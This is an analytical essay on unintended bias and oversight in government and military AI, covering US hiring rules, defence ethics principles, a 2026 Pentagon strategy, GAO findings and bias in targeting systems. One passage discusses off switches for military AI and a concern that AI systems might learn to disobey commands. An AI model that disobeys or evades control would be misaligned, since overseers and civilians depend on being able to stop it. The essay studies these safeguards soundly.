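In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, applied the same argument to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports its advice that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. The office argued that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision. It wanted to help agencies that had become too cautious and were missing out on better hiring.

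This depends on officials doing what many reviewers in experiments failed to do. Officials may also not review every case. If a tool recommends 20 of 200 applicants and the official carefully reads only those 20 files, the official has an independent reason for each of those 20 decisions, but the tool's output is the only basis for the other 180.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test is clearer but would cover trivial uses, such as software that sorts files by date. The AI Act has a better compromise, which exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks but never a listed system that profiles people. A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty, but lawmakers kept it.

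### Paperwork, policing and small agencies

Agencies can fill in every field and still have a biased system. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the work should not become "a box-checking exercise". Schneier objects in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that most inventory entries are only one sentence long. But without the inventories, nobody outside Homeland Security could have noticed the deleted safeguards. Requiring agencies to publish results, such as error rates by group and the share of appeals that succeed, would be more informative than requiring them to confirm that an assessment exists.

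The rules are weakest where the state has the most power over people. The AI Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, and police forces register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. M-25-21 leaves out national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven practices. It does cover ordinary federal policing, and more than half of the Justice Department's reported AI uses support law enforcement.

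Governments reply that publishing how a system detects crime would help criminals avoid it. This is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but not from an independent inspector such as Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority.

Even a small agency needs a test, an assessment, an independent reviewer and continued monitoring for each high-impact use of AI. Brookings found that 11 agencies with fewer than 1,000 staff reported only 60 uses between them. The Omnibus simplifies documentation for smaller companies but has no equivalent for a small town that builds its own system. OMB says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk and that agencies should reuse one another's assessments. Reuse saves money, but an assessment from one place may not hold for different people elsewhere.

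A small agency may also have too few cases to detect a bias, however much it spends. Even Amsterdam's pilot was too small. But four towns, each with as many applications as the pilot, could detect a gap of that size if they used the same model and threshold and pooled their results.

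## What do defence policies require?

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, and the main US rules for civilian agencies leave out national security systems, so armed forces mostly set their own requirements. The United States, NATO and Britain have each adopted a short list of principles that includes taking steps against unintended bias. None of the lists specifies how to measure bias, how much is acceptable or what to do for people it has already harmed. The US principles are still in place, but since January 2026 the Pentagon has put more emphasis on deploying AI quickly.

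### What the Defense Innovation Board wanted

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that "would inadvertently cause harm to persons". "Governable" meant that a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and that a person or automatic mechanism should be able to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaved.

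AI researchers usually call the first of these goals fairness. The Board avoided that word because of a military saying that fights should not be fair. The department wants an unfair advantage over its adversaries, partly in the hope of deterring them from starting a war. A principle called "fair" would have been easy to misread, although the military sense of the word has little to do with how a system treats different groups of people. A promotion model, for example, can treat men and women alike without helping an adversary.

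The Board expected the principle to matter more outside combat. Armed forces already intend to harm their adversaries when this is legal and ethical, and using AI doesn't change the rules they fight under. But in personnel offices, AI could harm the department's own people in new ways. For example, a model that learns from past promotions could repeat the bias in those decisions, holding back the service members it was supposed to help.

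The Board also worried that models that predict misconduct could lead superiors to treat innocent people unfairly. Suppose a tool looks for security risks among 100,000 service members, of whom 100 are risks. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 90 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so about eleven in twelve of the people flagged are innocent. If the tool wrongly flags 2% of people with relatives abroad, they are twice as likely as their colleagues to be investigated without cause.

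The Board therefore wanted personnel to have a way to dispute a tool's evaluation and obtain redress. Neither the principles the department later adopted nor the British ones include such a process.

The Board's reasoning is less convincing for combat. An army that intends to harm enemy fighters does not intend to harm civilians whom a system mistakes for fighters, so bias in choosing targets could cause the kind of harm the principle is about.

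The Board wanted systems to be biased towards sparing civilians. It also argued more generally that every AI system has some bias, because people choose its data, its measures of success and where to use it. It wrote in a footnote that "continual emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading".

### Why the Board did not require a complete off switch

The Board considered requiring that the department be able to disable every AI system completely. It decided against this because the department already has weapons without AI that can't be turned off or recalled after a certain point, such as many missiles once they are in flight. A stricter rule for AI could prevent the department from building a missile with a better guidance system while allowing it to keep the older one. The Board added that it was not unreasonable to worry about AI systems learning to disobey commands.

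It suggested several ways to limit harm when a person can't intervene in time. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far, and the department could similarly limit the type or amount of force a system may use. The department could also keep AI systems for cyber operations separate from one another, so that a fault in one does not spread, or require further authorisation for some operations. Systems in high-risk uses should also be able to recognise when they are outside the conditions they were built for, and then halt or ask a person for guidance.

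These limits have to be in place before a system is used. A drone that loses its radio link can't receive an order to stop, but it can still follow a rule to return to base after ten minutes without contact.

The Board also wanted clear responsibility for mistakes. Developers, testers and buyers would answer for the system's design, and commanders for how they used it, provided they had enough information to make an informed choice. After a war, the state would answer for breaches of international law. However, the Board warned that the US government protects some defence suppliers from having to pay for harm to third parties, which may encourage those suppliers to take more risks.

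### What changed when the department adopted the principles

The Department of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020 but changed their wording. In *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, it promised to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The earlier wording used "avoid" instead of "minimize" and referred to harm to persons.

The first change matters less than it may seem, because both versions require only deliberate steps. An office that tested a model and still missed a bias would have complied with either. "Minimize" is also more realistic, because no system can treat every group equally by every measure. But it implies that some bias will remain, and the department did not say how much it would accept or who would decide.

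Dropping the reference to harm made the principle broader and vaguer. For example, a model that predicts breakdowns might underestimate the wear on one type of truck. The adopted version covers this unintended bias, but the Board's version might not, because the bias may never hurt anyone. The adopted version also gives no reason to deal with a biased promotion model before the truck model, whereas the Board's version made harm to people the main concern.

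In the "governable" principle, the department also replaced the Board's phrase "unintended harm or disruption" with "unintended consequences", which systems must be able to detect and avoid. The department must still be able to disengage or deactivate systems, but the principle no longer includes the Board's words "human or automated". A drone with only a remote off switch could therefore satisfy it, even though an enemy could jam the signal.

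The department made the text firmer in some ways, writing about what it "will" do where the Board had mostly written about what "should" happen. But the Board had also wanted people to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, and the adopted text mentions only the systems' development, deployment and use.

A year later the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles in a memo and applied them to AI "of any scale", in both warfighting and business. The memo added six tenets for putting them into practice. One was a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of a model's confidence and feedback from users. In 2022 the department divided the work into 64 tasks, which it called lines of effort.

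### How Britain turned a principle into tasks

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists Bias and Harm Mitigation as its fourth principle. The principle requires those responsible for a system to "proactively mitigate the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms", both when they first introduce the system and when it learns, changes or moves to a new use.

The British wording covers three things the American bias principle leaves out. It gives the duty to the people responsible for each system, treats harm as a problem even when there is no bias, and still applies after release. Suppose a face recognition gate at a British base wrongly stops 1% of staff, and the ministry moves it to a base abroad where it wrongly stops 5%. Under the British principle, the move is a reason to check for bias again. The American principle on reliability would also require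 testing the gate for its defined use, but not specifically for bias.

The ministry's explanation lists several kinds of harm, including breaches of privacy, discrimination and "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability". It excludes harms that existing law and ethics accept, such as lawful injuries to enemy fighters. Teams must assess the remaining harms and mitigate them "wherever possible". They should also manage their datasets carefully, set performance thresholds and apply strict criteria before using an existing system in a new context.

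None of the five British principles mentions switching a system off. The second requires clearly defined means of human control, which can take different forms. The ministry gives the example of defending a ship against hypersonic weapons, where a person might react too slowly to approve each shot. People could instead control the system by setting its limits in advance. The ministry rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

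Two years later, the UK Ministry of Defence gave detailed instructions in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Two of its paragraphs, reproduced in a supplier's *Bias and Harm Mitigation Analysis* (Kennedy-Long, 2026), turn the fourth principle into tasks. Teams must analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for "unwanted bias that may lead to unintentional harms". Where harm may arise, they must develop ways to monitor and mitigate it.

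For the gate, a team would check whether the training photographs included enough people like the staff at the new base. It would also compare how often the gate wrongly stopped people from different groups. If one group was wrongly stopped more often, the team would need a plan, such as counting wrong stops each week and having a guard check passes by hand. This is more useful than a promise to minimise bias, because an inspector can ask to see the analysis and the plan. But the two paragraphs don't specify a measure or a maximum gap between groups, so a team could choose a measure that makes its system look good.

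Kennedy-Long's document also shows a weakness of this kind of paperwork. In it, a supplier analyses its own product, a training platform for armed forces. An AI model helped draft the analysis, and a named person then signed it off. The analysis may be correct, but an outside test would be better evidence.

Seventeen defence organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the body that buys equipment, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit annual statements backed by auditable evidence, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They can delegate much of the work and are not responsible for checking individual systems. In October 2025 the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, but they still had gaps in skills and data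 management.

That report assesses how well the organisations have prepared, so it doesn't show whether any particular system is biased. *Supporting Resources*, a guide made with the ministry's research laboratory, says the public also can't see the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks. Publishing the toolkit would let outsiders judge whether its questions are good without revealing how any weapon works.

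### How the American wording spread

NATO adopted its own principles for responsible use of AI in October 2021. Its members agreed to take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and in datasets. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The declaration contains a similar commitment and also covers training to reduce automation bias, which the 2020 American principles don't mention.

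| Text | Unintended bias | Other unintended effects | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Take steps to avoid bias that would harm people | Detect and avoid harm or disruption | By a person or automatically |
| US Department of Defense, 2020 | Take steps to minimise it | Detect and avoid unintended consequences | Be able to disengage or deactivate it |
| NATO, 2021 | Take steps to minimise it, including in datasets | Detect and avoid unintended consequences | Be able to take steps such as deactivation |
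| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Mitigate the risk, including after changes or redeployment | Mitigate the risk of harm | Not mentioned, but human control required |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Take steps to minimise it | Detect and avoid unintended consequences | Be able to respond, for example by deactivating it |

The shared wording helps allies who use one another's equipment, because a supplier can prepare one set of documents for all of them. But the allies may still reach different conclusions. One country might compare false alarms between groups while another compares only average accuracy, and both could report that they had minimised bias. The Declaration is also not legally binding, so a country that ignores it faces no formal penalty.

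### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a new AI strategy. It was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a speech three days later, Hegseth rejected "equitable AI".

The department calls its principle on unintended bias "equitable". The Board chose that word to avoid the trouble it expected from "fair", but "equitable" also caused trouble six years later. The strategy by the Department of War (2026) says that diversity policies and "social ideology" have no place in the department, and it does not use the phrase "equitable AI". This suggests that Hegseth was objecting to political views in AI models, not to checking whether a model makes more mistakes about some people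 than others. But an official who has to defend the cost of a bias test may not want to rely on that distinction.

The strategy forbids models whose "ideological 'tuning'" stops them from giving objectively truthful answers. It gave the department's Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying AI.

Testing a model's answers for objectivity is worthwhile because a model that distorts facts can mislead a commander. But a model can pass such a test and still treat groups of people unequally, as it can under the civilian rules on "unbiased" language models.

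The department also had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. The strategy calls for models without suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Understandably, the department doesn't want a company to decide during a war which lawful missions its software may support. But a lawful use may be untested. For example, a language model that works well for summarising supply reports may be unreliable at deciding whose security clearance to review. If the supplier can't restrict that use, the department has to test the model for it, as its own 2020 principle on reliability requires.

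*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes new instructions for buyers, released on 20 October, that include templates for requesting documents from suppliers and contract language on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The department must obtain enough information to judge whether a language model complies. According to the guidance, a company reselling someone else's model may have less information than the original developer. Offices can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, so a buyer could also ask for error rates by group, though nothing in Harper's account suggests that this is required.

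### Which safeguards can the department waive?

The strategy also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth listed testing and certification as possible obstacles to fast experimentation, along with contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing.

The ethical principles and the 2021 tenets come from memos by department leaders, not from Congress. The new board can't waive the laws of war or a test that Congress has required, but it could presumably waive a bias test that an office made compulsory only because of those memos. Few people outside the department would know about the waiver unless someone published it. A public list of waivers, with secret details removed, would at least let Congress see whether the board mostly removes duplicate forms or useful tests.

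The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, who since August 2025 has also overseen the office in charge of responsible AI. That office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official. The under secretary is therefore responsible both for removing obstacles and for the office that may want to keep some of them. This could lead to sensible compromises, but the responsible AI staff no longer report directly to a more senior official who might take their side.

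### Do the 2020 principles still apply?

The 2020 principles formally still apply. The January strategy neither names nor revokes them, though it orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new directives. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still described the department's approach to responsible AI as a way of carrying out the principles. The department's web page announcing them now has a banner saying that the page is part of a historical collection and may be outdated. The banner doesn't repeal the principles, but it gives staff little encouragement to follow them.

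The principles also have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told NPR that the six principles were in a memo, not a formal department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She said people who build AI for the department understood that the principles were important, but they weren't rules.

The GAO surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Most teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations, which may be a good sign because it means those teams had looked for risks.

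Some of the projects were at an early stage, so a missing monitoring plan may not be a failure yet. Because of how the GAO chose the ten projects, its findings also can't be generalised to the department's other AI uses, which totalled 378 by February 2026. Still, monitoring is easiest to design early. A team that waits until deployment may find that its system doesn't record the data needed for monitoring.

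According to the audit details in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter setting out how often it must meet. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from 2022 were incomplete.

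By February 2026, the responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. There were 378 AI uses, or 126 for each person. The division doesn't have to inspect every system itself, because the armed services and agencies do most of the inspections, but they can't always do them alone. A respondent from the Marine Corps said that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and one from the Air Force said that there was too little information about the data and algorithms in companies' models.

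The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to NPR.

### The argument over speed

The Department of War argues that delay can also kill, because soldiers may die if an adversary adopts better AI while their own side is still testing. Under Secretary Emil Michael said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department accepts in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

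The strategy also calls for giving AI tools to the people who will use them, collecting their feedback within days and sending out improvements quickly. Early use by a few people can reveal problems that another year in a laboratory would not, which fits Collingridge's preference for technologies whose mistakes are found quickly.

Critics reply that speed multiplies the harm from an unnoticed fault. According to NPR, AI researchers and international organisations have long warned that weapons with little human control could endanger soldiers and civilians and make wars escalate quickly. The GAO argues instead that careful development helps troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence. The department once made the same argument in its 2022 plan, which presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitation, because soldiers who have seen a tool fail may stop using it even after someone fixes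 it.

Neither side can be right about every system. Suppose a tool for finding roadside bombs would save five soldiers a month, so that delaying it for two more months of testing would lead to ten more deaths. If the tests have a one in five chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, testing saves six lives on average. That is fewer than the ten lost to the delay, so the department should release the tool now. If the chance is one in two, testing saves 15 lives on average, and the department should wait. A short first round of testing is often the best way to estimate that chance.

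The strategy applies the same preference for speed to nearly everything. The Defense Innovation Board made a better recommendation in 2019, which was to sort the department's AI uses by risk. Mature technology in low-risk uses would go ahead quickly, and less mature technology or uses with serious consequences would get more scrutiny. For example, a tool that drafts supply orders could be in use within a week, while one that helps choose missile targets would take longer.

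The strategy also requires the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Thirty days is too short to detect a bias by monitoring alone, which took 19 weeks in the earlier example with error rates of 3% and 2%. If a supplier releases a new model every two months, the department would replace the model twice in those 19 weeks, and the results for the first model might not apply to the third.

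The department could solve much of this problem by keeping a large set of old cases with known answers. The same test needs about 3,800 cases per group. Collecting and checking them takes months, but a computer could then run each new model on all of them overnight. The set would have to include the groups and conditions that matter, and staff would need to keep adding cases from recent operations. Most of the cost of preparing the set comes with the first model, so a department that plans to change models often has more reason to pay for it.

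### A draft for international rules

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their experts' draft text included measures against unintended bias in the weapons' AI and automation bias in the people operating them. It also called for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in time.

"In time" is a useful addition to the American wording, because a system that operators can switch off only five minutes after an attack would meet a requirement for an off switch without preventing the attack. The acceptable delay depends on the weapon. An operator might have an hour to recall a slow drone circling an area, but only seconds to stop a system that shoots at incoming missiles.

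The Geneva talks began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. The experts' mandate was to draft elements of an international instrument and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even a binding text would leave each country to test its own weapons, unless the experts also agree on what evidence countries must show one another.

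## What would bias in a targeting system be, and could anyone detect it?

Armed forces use two main types of AI system to help choose targets. Decision support systems suggest targets or estimate how many civilians are near them, and people decide whether to attack. Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without anyone approving each one. Either type could put some civilians in more danger than others without anyone intending it. The methods that reveal unintended bias in a welfare office work much less well in a war.

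In August 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo. They define a military AI system as biased if it is unintentionally inclined towards or against certain people in a systemic and unfair way. Bruun and Bo relied on published research, interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed invented cases, so their report explains how bias could lead to harm but doesn't measure bias in any real system.

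### Mistaking civilians for threats, or missing them

An army whose enemy wears no uniform has to rely on indirect signs, such as how people communicate and move. Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although many migrant workers use them too.

Suppose a city has 1,000 fighters, 90,000 settled civilians and 10,000 migrant workers. A system that relies partly on phone use flags as fighters 60% of the actual fighters (600 people), 0.5% of the settled civilians (450) and 3% of the migrants (300). Migrants are 10% of the city's civilians but 40% of the civilians the system wrongly flags.

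Other signs can mislead in the same way. Men who carry rifles together may be hunting or celebrating a wedding. Someone who shouts, or doesn't respond to a warning, may have a disability that the developers never considered. A system that looks for temporary command centres could mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity if its training data include few examples of local customs.

A system can also fail to detect civilians. If its training images show nobody in a wheelchair, it may not detect wheelchair users near a target. SIPRI also describes systems that use phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present. Suppose the software assumes that 80% of people carry an active phone. In a poor neighbourhood where only 40% do, it will detect 40 phones among 100 people and estimate only 50 people. The commander would then consider only half the true danger to civilians.

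Some of these errors begin with inequalities in society. For example, if the news shows more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than white ones, a model trained on those pictures may be quicker to identify Black people as threats. Others come from developers' choices. At the workshop, the experts discussed a weapon that did not fire when it detected arms raised above the head, but people in some cultures may surrender differently. Surrender is also rare, so there are few examples to train a model on.

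Bias can also develop during use. The share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so a system that is bad at detecting them will miss more civilians as the war goes on. If a system learns from its users' choices, it may reproduce one officer's prejudices.

People in places that are harder to observe can face more mistakes from a targeting system, even if the software treats every image by the same rules. The US military's Maven system, which helps to find targets, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data from 2024 reported by Air Force Times. The current version may be better. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time in clear conditions and 30% of the time in bad ones. It would be right 66% of the time in a region where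 10% of images are taken in bad conditions, but only 50% of the time in a region where half are.

### At which step could bias break the law?

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, matter most here. Distinction requires armed forces to attack only military objects, enemy fighters, and civilians directly taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.

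| Step | Possible bias | Rule most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a target looks like | The system treats prepaid phones as a sign of a fighter | Distinction |
| Verifying a suggested target | Staff accept the suggestion without considering bias | Precautions in attack |
| Estimating civilian harm | The system misses people without phones | Proportionality |
| Carrying out the attack | The weapon doesn't recognise a local way of surrendering | Distinction |

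A mistake caused by bias isn't automatically a breach. The proportionality rule requires commanders to judge reasonably what they could foresee, and a reasonable judgment can still be wrong. The rule on precautions is easier to break because a breach doesn't require proof that the harm was intended. SIPRI argues that negligence may be enough, for example if developers leave whole groups of civilians out of the data.

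The law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a system's biases. Suppose an armed force buys software without asking for test results, and the supplier knows that the software often fails to detect wheelchair users but doesn't tell the officer who relies on it. The officer may have acted reasonably on the available information, but the armed force may not have. If only the officer's knowledge mattered, armed forces would have a reason to avoid testing. It makes more sense to ask what the force could have learned from a feasible test.

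Experts also disagree about how specific the description of a target must be. Some think the law requires an individual assessment, which is hard to reconcile with relying on broad signs such as age or phone use. Others think the law gives armed forces wide discretion. Even if it does, using a sign that leads to foreseeable and systematic errors could be unlawful.

A fourth rule prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. It clearly protects prisoners, but states have not settled whether it also applies to choosing targets. If it does, using a system that regularly undercounts civilians from a minority could be illegal even when no single attack is disproportionate.

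### Why are the usual ways of detecting bias weaker in war?

Amsterdam could check which applicants its welfare model had wrongly flagged because officials investigated the applications. After an air strike, the attacking force often can't visit the site or question witnesses, and the explosion may have destroyed the evidence. If the force assumes that the people it killed were fighters unless someone proves otherwise, its records will make the targeting system look more accurate than it is.

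The missing evidence can also hide the bias. Suppose the army in the earlier example attacks one in ten of the people the system flagged, killing 60 fighters, 45 settled civilians and 30 migrants. Relatives and neighbours prove that 27 of the settled civilians were not fighters. Most of the migrants' families live abroad and can prove it for only three. The army's records then show 30 mistakes, of which 10% involved migrants. This matches the migrants' share of the civilian population, so an analyst would find no bias. In fact the army made 75 mistakes, and 40% of them involved migrants.

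Even when an armed force acknowledges an error, it may take a long time to do so. In early 2024 the United States struck targets in Iraq that it had identified with help from Maven. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, said there were reports that the strikes had killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty in a later review.

Complaints are also less useful here than in a benefits system, where someone who loses a benefit can appeal. People killed by a missile can't complain, and survivors may not know which country attacked them, let alone whether software suggested the target.

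Outside auditors rarely get access to targeting data, and sometimes the armed force using a system doesn't have the data it was trained on either. Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many other governments agree. As in civilian audits, lack of access to the data mainly makes the cause of a bias harder to find.

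War also changes the conditions that testers are trying to measure. People flee, families move in together, and fighters stop using the phones that gave them away. A lender can often collect months of decisions before its customers change much, but a finding about a city in the first month of a war may no longer hold in the third. Even a short period can sometimes provide enough decisions to analyze. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit 13,000 targets in Iran in about a month. With enough knowledge of what was at each site, analysts could compare error rates between regions or types of building.

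Speed makes it harder for people to catch mistakes before an attack. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. The first 1,000 targets in Iran took less than 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average isn't the review time per target, because staff can work in parallel and review targets before a war starts. But at that pace, a thorough review that began only after the system suggested a target would need a large staff.

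The harm is also permanent, and an army can at most compensate the survivors, so it has even more reason than a tax office to check a system for bias before using it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there is still no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

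The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Munitions experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile, as Just Security explains. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. In June President Trump said nobody had attacked the school on purpose.

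A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, and that it was not hit by a missile that missed the naval compound next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports its reasoning: the United States had not updated its targeting databases or confirmed that the building was military, and had acted recklessly despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

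The Pentagon had not published the results of its own investigation by 26 November. Members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to hold them back until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

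Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from journalists and unnamed officials. The school building had once been part of a military base, but by 2016 it had a new use and was walled off from the base, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Recent satellite pictures showed play areas and painted walls. The targeting information was apparently older than these changes.

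Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had recorded that the building was a school, but that the note went unnoticed because the computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

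Accounts differ on the part AI played. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including relying too much on AI technology from Palantir, the company behind Maven. Torpey (2026) summarises that investigation in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Earlier sources, quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had blamed the people who put together the target lists. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how the company has since made civilian protection part of its sales message.

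These accounts can all be partly true. The strike may have required an old database entry, an ignored warning, a lost note and a hurried review, so preventing any one of them might have saved the school. Investigators would need the records to find out which failures mattered and what the software showed planners about the age of the information. If it displayed a target based on a ten-year-old entry without giving the date, its design would be partly to blame. If it gave the date and planners ignored it, more of the blame would fall on them and on the time they had.

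No public evidence shows that Minab was a case of algorithmic bias. Even a fair algorithm would suggest the wrong target if its database listed a school as a military building. One strike also can't establish a systematic difference in error rates. Investigators would have to check many targets from the war to see whether out-of-date entries were more common for, say, schools than for factories, or in some provinces than in others.

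Officials seem to have discovered the harm quickly. An official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Nine months later, the public still had no official account of why it happened.

### What can armed forces still do?

Before using a system, an armed force can test it in realistic trials where the testers know the right answer. They could film the same actors carrying the same objects, first in the clothes of one local community and then in those of another, and check whether the system's assessment changes. Researchers test employers for bias in a similar way, by sending out identical résumés with different names. The testers could also place wheelchair users, children and people without phones near a mock target and count how many the system misses.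 If it missed nobody in 300 varied scenes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, and higher in conditions that the trial didn't include.

Many countries already review new weapons for legality. SIPRI suggests that reviewers check whether the training data suit the place where the military will use the system, and test for unequal results between demographic groups. But developers often build military systems on general models from private companies, which may not know where a military will use them.

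To recognise local dialects, families and religious customs, an army has to collect information about them, which can mean more surveillance of the civilians whom better data are supposed to protect. The army could ask advisers who know the area to review the signs the system relies on, which would catch some errors without tracking anyone.

During a war, an army can learn from targets it doesn't attack. It could pick some of the system's suggestions at random, watch those sites for a week, and record which turn out to be civilian. This isn't possible for urgent threats, but it is for many buildings, since they don't move, and it would provide some ground truth without killing anyone.

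After each operation, staff can compare what the system predicted with what happened. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". To avoid the problem with the migrants' families, reviewers should investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody has complained about. Satellite images and reports from residents can help when reviewers can't visit the site.

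Even when a thorough investigation of an incident can't prove bias, it can reveal a fault that affects other targets. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare military databases automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have caught the error in Minab, because information about the school was public. But it would protect people less well in places that public maps cover poorly, so the army would have to measure that difference too.

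An armed force can also avoid the uses in which bias is most dangerous. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted opposed using autonomous weapons in populated areas and wanted to limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. SIPRI recommends that staff cross-check a decision support system's suggestions against other sources and have enough time to do so. It also wants governments to hire people who understand bias before buying a system, and to state publicly what they think the law requires.

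### Can AI make attacks more ethical?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues that developers can reduce bias but not eliminate it. SIPRI agrees that no system will be entirely free of bias. The UK Ministry of Defence shares the concern about discriminatory outcomes but argues that using AI may sometimes lead to a more ethical outcome.

People make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. A system that detected a hospital or a child that a tired analyst missed could save lives.

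Bias in AI can't be eliminated, but that isn't enough to rule out every use of AI, because human bias can't be eliminated either. The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons aimed at people, because nobody can correct a mistake between the system's choice and the attack. Software that only warns staff that a target may be a school is less open to this objection, since a false warning usually wastes some of their time.

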